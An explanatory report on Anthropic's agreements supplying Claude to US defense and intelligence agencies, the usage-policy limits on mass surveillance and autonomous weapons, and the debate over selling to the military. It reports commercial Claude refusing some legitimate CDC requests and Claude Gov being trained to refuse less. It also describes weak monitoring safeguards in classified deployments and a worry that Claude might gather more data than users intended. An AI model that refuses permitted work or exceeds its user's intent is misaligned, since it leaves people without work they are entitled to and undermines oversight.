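# Anthropic's defense partnerships and its limits on military and intelligence use of Claude

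## The agreements that brought Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. Its main product, Claude, came out in March 2023. Claude is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and uses them to answer questions, summarize documents and write code. With the right tools, it can also carry out tasks with little supervision. Between June 2024 and August 2025, Anthropic made several agreements that brought Claude into the US military, the intelligence agencies and the civilian government. The agreements limited how Claude could be used, and a dispute over two of those limits ended the Pentagon's use of Claude in 2026.

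Anthropic first offered Claude to government customers in June 2024. *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced that Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet were available through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Intelligence agencies could get the models from the AWS Marketplace for the US Intelligence Community, and other government customers could use them in AWS GovCloud, a separate part of Amazon's cloud for government work. Most of the uses Anthropic suggested were civilian, such as reviewing documents and improving services to citizens, but it had also written contractual exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence. The announcement gave no classification level for either channel.

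Later in 2024, Anthropic became the first frontier lab (a developer of the most advanced models) to evaluate a model with the Energy Department in a Top Secret environment, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the Defense Department. Claude's regular use on classified networks began with Palantir.

### Palantir, Amazon and Impact Level 6

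Palantir sells data analysis software, mostly to government and defense customers. On November 7, 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership with AWS to supply the Claude 3 and 3.5 models to US intelligence and defense agencies.

Analysts at those agencies used Claude through Palantir's software, without dealing with Anthropic. When an analyst asked a question or ran an automated step, Palantir's AI Platform (AIP), which connects language models to the company's other products, sent Claude the request and the relevant material. Claude ran on Amazon SageMaker, a service for operating machine learning models, inside a secure environment that Palantir maintained on Amazon Web Services (AWS).

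That environment was accredited at Impact Level 6 on the Pentagon's scale for cloud security. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified information, and Level 6 covers data classified up to secret. TechCrunch's report on the deal, *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, put Level 6 one step below top secret. Few companies have the accreditation, which largely explains Palantir's role in the deal. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) pointed out that firms that had already mastered the government's contracting requirements had a head start in selling AI to it.

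Anthropic's role was narrow. In its lawsuit, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed the arrangement among the undisputed facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic supplied the model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then tested each new version before anyone could use it in operations. A deployed model did not change, and an upgrade meant replacing it with a newly trained one.

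The companies described the intended work in general terms, as processing large volumes of data, spotting patterns, reviewing documents and helping officials make decisions quickly while leaving the decisions to them. The only result they cited came from a commercial customer. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said an American insurer had used 78 AI agents running on AIP and Claude to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours.

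Anthropic made a second arrangement with Palantir in April 2025, for less sensitive work. It allowed Anthropic to offer the Claude application itself to public agencies through FedStart, Palantir's program for helping other software companies meet federal security rules. According to Business Wire's *Anthropic Joins Palantir’s FedStart Program to Deploy Claude Application*, the application is hosted on Google's cloud at Impact Level 5 and at the "High" tier of FedRAMP, the federal program that authorizes cloud services.

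### The Maven Smart System

The best-known military product to use Claude was Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employee protests, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. In May 2024, a five-year contract opened the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

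The fullest public explanation of the system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Maven gathers drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents onto one map. The version at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, which are separate from Claude, search the imagery and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. Within Maven, a user can select a box, see which aircraft or weapons are nearby, compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result.

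In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Claude could not have contributed to that result, since it was not available on Palantir's classified platform until November 2024.

Language models let Maven users question documents they have uploaded, set up assistants that draw on their unit's data, and build small automated functions without writing code. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, said the models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the computer-vision systems and help analysts work out an adversary's intentions. One anonymous official said the models sped up targeting fivefold, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but nobody has published measurements to support those figures.

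Maven used Claude largely because Claude was available on the classified networks where Maven runs. Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on those networks. AIP can work with many models, and Palantir's commercial customers choose from a catalog. Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters in March 2026 that Maven also used many prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude. One of their sources expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of the software to switch models.

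Meanwhile, Maven grew from more than 20,000 users in May 2025 to about 50,000 in January 2026, and a senior Pentagon official put the number above 100,000 that September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Much of the late growth came with the war against Iran. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that war. CSIS cites press reports that the military used Claude through Maven in the war, and through another Palantir system in the capture of Venezuela's former president, Nicolás Maduro. It is unclear from the reports how much of the work Claude did in either operation.

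The September figure is a poor measure of Claude's reach, because Maven had stopped using Claude by then. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that month that the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" and that about 90% of the move across classified systems was complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October Sankar said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

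### Claude Gov

The 2024 partnership used models from Anthropic's ordinary commercial families. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of custom models solely for US national security customers working in classified environments. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon had been using them since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* cited a person familiar with the product as saying that Claude Gov could run in top secret settings, a level above Palantir's 2024 environment.

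Anthropic listed strategic planning, operational support, intelligence analysis and threat assessment as possible uses of its Claude Gov models. It said it had changed the models in response to agencies' feedback. They were better at interpreting intelligence and defense documents and cybersecurity data, and more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security.

Claude Gov was also less likely to refuse requests involving classified files, military operations or threat analysis, according to Anthropic's complaint. Anthropic trains its commercial models to turn down some requests, and a model that refuses to work with classified documents is of little use to people who handle them all day. The commercial Claude also refused some prompts from a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in 2025, and Anthropic had to work with the government and outside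 partners to fix this.

Anthropic said Claude Gov had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. The company published no refusal rates or test scores with the announcement, so outsiders could not tell how large the changes were.

### The four CDAO awards

Until July 2025, Anthropic had reached the Pentagon mainly through other companies. That month it signed its first direct agreement with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the armed services.

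OpenAI had received the first award of this kind in June. On July 14, CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Each of the four awards had a ceiling of $200 million. The aim was to "develop agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas." Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* explained that an ordinary chatbot can suggest a vacation itinerary, while an agentic system can also book the hotel with the customer's credit card. CDAO did not specify the mission areas, but its contract notices covered both "warfighting and enterprise domains," where "enterprise" means office work such as personnel and purchasing.

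The headline sums were ceilings on what the Pentagon might eventually pay, and it committed about one percent of them at signing. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) (the Defense Department has also used that name since September 2025), the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 each to Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, the company that held xAI's award. It had committed just under $2 million to OpenAI in June, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). The four commitments totaled about $8 million, against a combined ceiling of $800 million. The rest depended on options that the Pentagon could decline.

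Later records show slow use of the agreements. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a contract-tracking site's entry for the OpenAI award, still listed a total commitment of $2.0 million in March 2026, nine months after signing. The site's entry for Anthropic, *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014*, listed $2.0 million in August 2025, a month into the agreement.

Sources differ on the length of the agreements. Anthropic described its agreement as a two-year prototype, and HigherGov lists it as running from July 15, 2025 to July 14, 2027. However, the Pentagon estimated in its notices that all four companies would finish their work in July 2026. OpenAI's end date later moved from June 2026 to June 2027, which made its term two years as well.

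Under its agreement, Anthropic was to find where advanced AI could help the Pentagon most, build working prototypes, and train them further on the department's data. It also promised to help defense experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI. Anthropic said in its complaint that the work consisted largely of identifying and defining possible projects, and that the Pentagon told it Claude was the best choice for some of them. The award was therefore smaller in practice than its ceiling suggests. It was also separate from Claude's earlier deployment in Maven through Palantir.

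### Clearance and the civilian government

A company needs a facility clearance before it can support classified projects. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the part of the Pentagon that vets contractors, granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The clearance covered Anthropic as an organization, and its software needed separate approval. In June 2025, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, the federal government's central purchasing agency, authorized Claude for FedRAMP High work and for Impact Levels 4 and 5, the highest cloud security levels for unclassified information.

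GSA then opened Claude to the rest of the government. Anthropic's *Federal government departments and agencies can now purchase Claude* announced that GSA had added Claude to its purchasing schedule, a list of products with terms already negotiated. On August 12, 2025, GSA (2025) offered Claude to agencies in all three branches for $1 each, for up to a year, with technical help from Anthropic. Members of Congress and the courts could join once their institutions approved.

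The court's order identifies the product in this last agreement as Claude Gov. GSA's announcement, the more direct source, lists Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government, and describes the latter as a service for sensitive unclassified work. Claude for Government is a different product from the models Anthropic built for classified networks, despite the similar name.

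## What the usage policy allowed and forbade, and whether it could be enforced

Every Claude customer agrees to a usage policy, and the commercial version rules out much ordinary military and intelligence work. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, forbade customers from using Claude to design or produce weapons or other systems meant to harm or kill people, or to track anyone's location or communications without consent. It counted facial recognition, predictive policing and "battlefield management applications" as forms of tracking. Customers also could not use Claude to break into computer systems or to find content for a government to censor. Police could use it for almost nothing except office work and searching for missing people.

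Anthropic later spelled out most of these bans. The *Usage Policy* in force in November 2026 forbids customers to build or run weapons software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement," or to mount weapons on drones. Its ban on tracking people also covers previously collected data. Anthropic has dropped its near-total ban on police use. It now forbids customers to have Claude make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest or charge, and it forbids any police use that violates civil liberties.

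Both versions of the usage policy let Anthropic write different rules for "certain governmental customers." The rules must suit the customer's mission and legal powers, and Anthropic itself must judge that they and the accompanying safeguards are enough to limit the harm. Its defense business depended on that judgment.

### How the exceptions grew

Anthropic announced the first exceptions in June 2024, and they covered only "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis." Its examples were fighting human trafficking, exposing covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military action so that diplomats could try to prevent it. The bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons remained. On a support page about the exceptions, Anthropic likewise wrote only that it "may allow" such analysis, within the law, for "carefully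 selected government entities." The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, the second level on Anthropic's scale of how dangerous a model could be.

By January 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the policy that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted permitted not only the analysis of foreign intelligence but also some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Collection is a significant step beyond analysis because it means gathering new information, not only studying what an agency already holds. Permitting offensive cyber operations was just as large a change, unless the 2024 ban on "malicious" operations is read as never having applied to lawful military ones. Meanwhile, Anthropic was tightening its rules for ordinary customers. In 2025, its *Usage Policy Update* announced a new section of the commercial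 policy on malicious attacks against computers and networks.

The rule on weapons is harder to trace. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025), a Semafor article from September, reported that Anthropic's policies still kept the Pentagon from using its models to make weapons. That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept any lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Those two bans were only part of what the contracts forbade, and since the two sides never signed a new agreement, some of the other restrictions presumably stayed in force.

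Anthropic argued in its complaint that its usage policy had always prohibited both uses. The published 2024 policy doesn't name either use, but its bans on weapons and on tracking people without consent are broad enough to cover both. The defense version needed explicit wording because Anthropic had relaxed the broader bans in that version. The court accepted as undisputed that the defense version had contained both limits "at all times," relying on a declaration by Anthropic's chief science officer.

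### Mass surveillance of Americans

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the fullest public definitions of the two limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence but ruled out "mass domestic surveillance." His main example was that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but powerful AI could combine them into full pictures of millions of people's lives.

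The limit therefore went beyond the law, as Anthropic intended. For example, the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's location history from the phone company, but federal agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without one. A policy allowing any lawful use would let an agency use Claude to analyze the data it had bought, but Anthropic's limit prohibited this, at least on a mass scale.

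Claude could help analyze a foreign army's messages. It could probably also help investigate one American suspected of spying, since Amodei endorsed counterintelligence and investigating one person is not mass surveillance. When US agencies intercept foreigners' messages, they also collect messages from Americans who wrote to them, and Anthropic's public wording does not settle whether Claude could search those. Anthropic also did not say how many people must be monitored for surveillance to count as "mass." The description of who is protected also varies slightly. The complaint refers to both "Americans" and "U.S. persons," a legal category that includes permanent residents, while "domestic" could also cover a foreign tourist in the United States.

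The policy's loose wording had already caused trouble in 2025, when Anthropic turned down federal law enforcement contractors who wanted to use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Albergotti reported that the restrictions affected the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Some contractors had few alternatives, because Claude on Amazon's GovCloud was in some cases the only leading model cleared for top secret work. Two senior Trump administration officials, speaking anonymously, complained that Anthropic used vague terms that it could interpret broadly, and worried that it was enforcing its rules selectively, based on its politics.

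The complaint about vagueness is better supported than the one about politics. Anthropic's policy did not define "domestic surveillance" in a law enforcement context, while OpenAI's banned "unauthorized monitoring of individuals," which implies that police with legal authority may monitor people. But the officials gave Albergotti no example of selective enforcement, and Anthropic had banned nearly all police uses in June 2024, seven months before the administration took office. Anthropic declined to comment.

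The refusals were also broader than the limit on mass surveillance that Anthropic later defended against the Pentagon. An FBI agent who follows one suspect under a court order is conducting surveillance, but not mass surveillance. Anthropic knew about the work only because the contractors had asked for permission, and a rule is easiest to enforce in such cases.

### Lethal autonomous warfare

Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and choose and attack targets automatically. The limit did not cover partly autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, which he called vital to the defense of democracy. He objected to full autonomy with models he considered too unreliable and without proper oversight, but he did not rule it out permanently. The wording in Anthropic's complaint is similar, "lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight."

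The Pentagon has its own rule on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it rewrote in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon in much the same way, as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It allows these weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before fielding.

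The word "appropriate" can be interpreted broadly. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing when and where to switch a weapon on, with nobody approving the individual targets. Such a weapon could satisfy the directive and still break Anthropic's limit. The Pentagon can also revise the directive, or waive the review in an emergency, but it needs a supplier's agreement to change a contract.

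Anthropic's wording also has a gap. The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if it chooses and attacks targets itself, even when a person is watching and can call off the attack. It is debatable whether such a weapon takes humans out of the loop "entirely", because the person watching arguably provides oversight. The limit also applied only to Claude, so the Pentagon remained free to build autonomous weapons with other software.

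### Targeting support and the Minab strike

Most military work with Claude fell far short of full autonomy. In Palantir's Maven Smart System, Claude was one of several AI tools that helped to find targets, rank them and match weapons to them, while people decided whether to strike. Anthropic's commercial policy would forbid this as battlefield management, even if not as targeting. The defense terms allowed it, and the Pentagon read them the same way. In a March 2026 memo that the court reproduced in part, Emil Michael wrote that the contract with the prime contractor "clearly permitted" the use of Claude in the department's warfighting systems.

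The hardest test of this rule came on February 28, 2026, the first day of US operations against Iran, when a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026), Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organizations concluded that the missile was probably a US-made Tomahawk. By June the Pentagon was investigating but had not publicly accepted responsibility.

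That month Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in the strike. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he answered (Manson and Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*). He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies. He thought the military had followed the company's principle that a human makes the final decision.

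The Next Web objected that Amodei could not know this if he did not know how the military had used Claude. The objection is right about the strike itself, because Amodei had no means of checking. He could reasonably infer from Maven's design that a person had ordered the attack, and if so, any help from Claude was of a kind the contract allowed.

More fundamentally, the limit requires a human decision but sets no standard for a good one. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, warned that faster targeting could reduce human approval to a "rubber stamp." US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. That figure alone does not show that anyone rushed, since many teams work in parallel and planners can prepare targets long before a war. Still, an officer who approved a strike after a few seconds'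 thought would have satisfied Anthropic's rule as Amodei described it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once directed Project Maven, told a workshop at Stanford that officers might use the time AI saves them to make more decisions instead of better ones.

Directive 3000.09 raises the question of how much human judgment is enough, but it arguably does not govern Maven. The directive applies to weapon systems, and Maven is mainly a tool for finding targets and planning strikes.

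Anthropic did not want to judge individual strikes. In March 2026 it wrote that its two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas" and that operational decisions belonged to the military. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether he was comfortable with Claude's role in killing people faster, he gave a similar answer, saying that he supported a more effective US military and that policy had to stay with its decision makers.

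### What Anthropic could enforce

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training the model to behave well, monitoring how people use it, and binding customers by contract. Each protection was weaker or absent in Claude Gov, the version for classified networks, as the court explained in its August 2026 order.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model refuses some harmful requests | The model refuses less, especially with classified material |
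| Monitoring | Safeguards detect harmful use as it happens and can sometimes block it | A safeguard records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the safeguard cannot block anything |
| Contract | Anthropic can warn, suspend or cut off a customer who breaks the usage policy | Looser rules apply, and Anthropic cannot see how the customer uses the model or shut it down |

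Training is the only layer of enforcement that still works when Anthropic is absent, because its effects are part of the model. It is a crude way to enforce a contract, as the commercial model's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showed. The court's order does not give the subject of the refused requests, but they may have concerned dangerous pathogens, since Anthropic bans help with biological weapons. The government's lawyers later repeatedly cited the refusals against Anthropic. The court found no evidence that the agency thought the refusals were malicious or careless, or that it was unhappy with Anthropic's fix.

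A model can mistakenly help with a forbidden project, just as it can mistakenly turn away disease experts. The request usually contains little information about the program behind it. A payroll office and a surveillance program could send identically worded requests to match two lists of names and addresses. Training could stop some blatant requests, but it could not reliably stop someone who breaks a large task into harmless-looking pieces.

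On its commercial service, Anthropic can monitor many requests for such patterns and suspend the account responsible, but it had given up that ability on classified networks. There, the government and its contractors decided whether and how to use the risk scores, though theirs was the conduct the limits were supposed to restrain.

The court called the defense policy "a purely contractual limit" and found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not change a model or turn it off once it was in place. Some of the promises also applied to the Pentagon indirectly, because the companies that had agreed to the usage policy were those that ran the platforms, such as Palantir.

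Most of these facts come from Anthropic's own witnesses. In a sworn declaration, Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, described the company's lack of access, the monitoring in Claude Gov and the looser defense rules. Anthropic had a reason to stress how little control it had, because the Pentagon had justified designating the company a supply chain risk partly by the fear that it would disable Claude during an operation.

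The evidence is still strong. The Pentagon tests the models and controls the systems they run on, so it was in a good position to contradict Ramasamy, and it had a strong motive to do so. It offered no evidence against him on access, and its lawyers relied on his account of the testing. They also told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern." The admission was also awkward for Anthropic, which advertises limits on military use and gains nothing by swearing that it cannot enforce them.

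The limits still have some value. Government lawyers and contractors have reasons to respect a written term, and someone who saw a violation could report it to Anthropic, Congress or the press. Anthropic could then protest, sue or end the agreement. It could also refuse to supply the next model, which would be a serious threat because models go out of date within months. But each remedy depends on someone with a security clearance noticing the violation and being willing to report it. Even then, Anthropic could not stop a customer from running the model it already had.

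## Anthropic's case for selling to the military with limits, and the case against selling

Anthropic supplied Claude to the military without being able to see how the military used it. Between October 2024 and February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in two long essays and a public statement why the company sold to the military. He reasoned that powerful AI will have military uses whoever builds it, that democracies need to be ahead of autocracies when it arrives, and that a few uses would either damage democracy or exceed what today's models can do. Another premise, from Anthropic's deal announcements, is that a cautious company does more good by selling than by staying away.

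### The argument for arming democracies

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at once. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) imagines 50 million such AIs working for one government. They could coordinate swarms of armed drones, make sense of the world's electronic communications, and advise on strategy as a "virtual Bismarck." He compared fighting that country without similar AI to a war between mice and humans. He also thought nobody could stop the technology, because if one company declined to build it, others would do so "nearly as fast," and if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going.

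The Pentagon's dealings support the point about other companies. It made awards of the same size to OpenAI, Google and xAI in 2025, and when it dropped Claude in 2026, it moved most of the work to other models within months. But if the military can replace Claude so easily, Anthropic's sales did less to defend democracy than Amodei's argument suggests, which weakens the case for selling.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" to keep democracies ahead. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its rivals. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share AI's benefits with countries that supported the coalition. Eventually, its rivals would be better off accepting the same deal than continuing to compete. Anthropic announced its partnership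 with Palantir the following month.

Amodei argued in the January 2026 essay that a lead in AI would matter so much because each generation of AI helps build the next, so a small advantage could grow until nobody could catch up. He doubted that nuclear weapons would protect a country that fell behind, since powerful AI might find its submarines or attack the satellites that detect missile launches. He wrote of arming democracies, "I simply don't think there is any other way."

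This is a better argument for national policy than for any particular contract. Amodei called blocking China's access to chips and chipmaking tools "perhaps the most important single action we can take," and Anthropic could lobby for that without selling the Pentagon anything. The Claude models of 2024 were also far less capable than the systems he was describing, and mostly helped analysts get through documents. The essays support the contracts only if one also assumes that the military needs years of practice with weaker models before the strong ones arrive, or that Anthropic in particular ought to be the supplier.

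Anthropic asserted the second of these more than it argued for it. In a November 2024 sales document, Anthropic and Palantir said their partnership "facilitates the responsible application of AI." In another, from July 2025, Anthropic wrote that its safety testing, governance work and strict usage policies made Claude "uniquely suited" to national security work.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a fuller defense when asked about the Palantir deal in *evhub's Shortform*, his thread on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. He wrote that anyone who takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously has to engage with the US government, and that trying to block it from using AI "is not a viable strategy." Tao Lin, another user, was inclined to support the deal but disagreed about blocking, arguing that military projects often get stuck in bureaucracy and that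 an exclusive deal with an old-fashioned contractor could plausibly delay military AI by two years or more.

Amodei later told CBS News that uniformed officers had said losing Claude would set them back six months, twelve months or maybe longer (*Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, February 2026). Those officers had already built their work around Claude, so their estimate is a poor guide to what would have happened if Anthropic had never sold to them. Still, both their estimate and Lin's guess suggest that abstaining would have delayed the military's use of AI, perhaps by a year or two, but not prevented it.

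Amodei told CBS News that, to Anthropic's knowledge, nobody in the field had run into either of the two limits. He meant this as reassurance that the limits had not hindered the military, but it could also mean that they had prevented nothing. The clearest benefit of supplying the military was probably that Anthropic had something to withhold. The same essays from a company with no military customers could not have forced the Pentagon to argue in public about whether it wanted an AI model for mass surveillance.

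### Different reasons for the two limits

Amodei's general rule in the January 2026 essay was that democracies should defend themselves with AI in every way that does not make them resemble the autocracies they oppose. He applied it to four tools that could help a government seize or keep power. He called mass propaganda and mass surveillance of a country's own people "bright red lines." He thought fully autonomous weapons and AI for strategic decisions were harder cases because democracies also have legitimate uses for them.

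The limits that Anthropic defended a month later do not follow that division. It held out over surveillance, one of the red lines, and autonomous weapons, one of the harder cases, but propaganda was not among its final demands. Amodei's February list of work that Claude already did for the national security agencies included operational planning, which is closely related to the strategic advice that had worried him. He did not explain these differences.

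Amodei argues that the law on surveillance has relied on a practical obstacle that AI removes. Besides the purchase of personal data, he gave the example of conversations in public places. The government could probably record all of them without violating the Constitution, but until now it could not have sorted through the recordings. AI could transcribe and connect them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He told CBS News that such collection "was just never useful before the era of AI."

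Better models make this problem worse, so the surveillance limit would still be needed as Claude improved. New legislation could make it unnecessary. Amodei said he would support a civil liberties law or even a constitutional amendment, and he agreed with his interviewer that a company and the Pentagon should not be settling such questions in the long run. He thought Congress should settle them but was too slow to rely on for now. It is less clear what he would do if Congress approved the practice. He described domestic mass surveillance as an abuse of the government's authority "even where it's technically legal," and that objection would still apply if Congress authorized it.

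Anthropic also had a smaller, technical worry about surveillance. It feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Amodei's first objection to autonomous weapons was technical. He wrote in his February 26 statement that the best AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. In the CBS interview the next day, he listed the likely errors: shooting a civilian, firing on friendly troops, or failing to show the judgment a soldier would. When the interviewer objected that Boeing does not tell the military what to do with its aircraft, he replied that a general has a good idea of how an aircraft works, whereas AI is new and changes very quickly.

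Amodei indicated that this limit could be temporary. Fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense," he wrote in the statement, and he told CBS that Anthropic was "not categorically against" them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, including prototypes in a closed test environment, so it was willing to help develop weapons that its contract prohibited. By Amodei's account, the Pentagon was not interested unless it could do whatever it wanted from the start. Amodei did not name a test or an error rate in the statement or the interview that would show the weapons were ready, so the decision would presumably have stayed with Anthropic.

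His other reason was the danger of concentrated control, which more reliable drones would increase. A human army depends on the cooperation of many soldiers, some of whom may refuse an unlawful order, while a drone army might need only a handful of people to command it. In the January essay, Amodei called having too few "fingers on the button" his main fear, and suggested that branches of government other than the executive might have to share oversight. To CBS News, he described 10 million drones under one person or a small group and asked who would be able to say no.

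Amodei's emphasis moved from power in January to reliability in February. The two reasons are compatible, and he gave both in both months. But reliability was easier to raise with a customer, because telling the Pentagon that a product isn't ready is less insulting than telling it that a future president might turn the product on Americans. In a January email quoted by the court, Amodei told the department that Anthropic's proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and were not meant to second-guess its expertise in running operations.

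### The case for not selling at all

Much of the early criticism accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. Futurism, a technology news site, wrote after the November 2024 deal that an alliance with a "shadowy defense contractor" felt at odds with Anthropic's claim to put safety at the frontier. Creative Collaboration's *Claude AI to process secret government data through new Palantir deal* (2024), a repost of an Ars Technica article, called the partnership "an ethical minefield" for a company that had marketed itself as ethical and safe.

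Whether the charge holds depends on what "safety" means. If it means that AI should not help to hurt people, selling to an army is hard to defend. Hubinger used the word more narrowly, to mean preventing catastrophes, and worried about what he called "Everything-Bagel AI Safety," which also requires a company to prevent every possible misuse by the government. One self-described frequent critic of Anthropic agreed with him that AI's gravest risks depend little on military technology, but feared that defense work would impair Anthropic's judgment and make the company harder to hold accountable. Amodei argues that an AI-powered dictatorship would itself be a catastrophe, so helping democracies resist one is part of the mission.

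Hubinger defended a narrower set of uses than Anthropic later sold. He wrote that using Claude for intelligence analysis seemed "definitely fine" and that other lines would need careful thought. By 2026 the military was using Claude in a targeting system, and the terms for military use allowed offensive cyber operations.

Another LessWrong user objected to Hubinger's narrow definition on technical grounds, arguing that, other things being equal, developers should expect more lethal misbehavior from models they have trained to kill. No public evidence shows that Anthropic trained Claude to kill. It did train Claude Gov to refuse fewer military requests, and outsiders cannot check for side effects because Anthropic has not published results from its safety tests.

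Hubinger also gave one of the few accounts of how staff received the deal. He wrote that Anthropic had been "extremely forthright about this internally" and that the partnership had not surprised him. A second employee replied to a user who doubted that the work would stop at intelligence analysis, and said they had checked internally that the June 2024 terms still applied. Hubinger had shown his post to Anthropic before publishing it, and two people who chose to defend the deal are a poor sample of the staff.

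The most serious strategic criticism is of the entente. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, a physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute, called the strategy "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests," whatever one's ethics or politics. His central worry is that nobody yet knows how to control AI that outperforms people at everything. Without that knowledge, the winner of the race would gain a system it could not control, and racing would leave less time to learn how.

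Amodei accepts part of this. He wrote that AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control, and that building them carefully is "in genuine tension" with staying ahead of autocracies. He proposes denying China chips for a few years and using the time gained to work on safety. This answers Tegmark only if the democracies do slow down once they are ahead. In an earlier essay, Amodei hoped that adversaries would eventually give up competing, but in 2026 he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop. A government that expects to face a militarily superior coalition has a strong reason to race harder. Selling Claude to the Pentagon is a small but visible part of that competition.

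Critics also suspected that the principles were a cover for revenue. In its report on the January 2026 essay, The Decoder noted that some critics pointed to the Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Stephen Fowler, a LessWrong user, called Hubinger's reasoning "overly convenient" because it spared Hubinger from risking his job. Fowler later conceded that his comment had opened too confrontationally but stood by its questions. Another user predicted that Anthropic would allow weapons development if it became profitable enough, arguing that a usage policy is not a commitment.

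Later events support Anthropic more on this point than on most others. The Pentagon committed only about $2 million of the $200 million at signing, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave up the relationship to keep its two limits. Amodei said Anthropic had also forgone several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The user who distrusted usage policies was still partly right, because Anthropic repeatedly loosened its terms as its military business grew and offered in the final negotiations to drop most of the remaining ones. Military customers can also bring a company influence and prestige, which the contract figures don't include.

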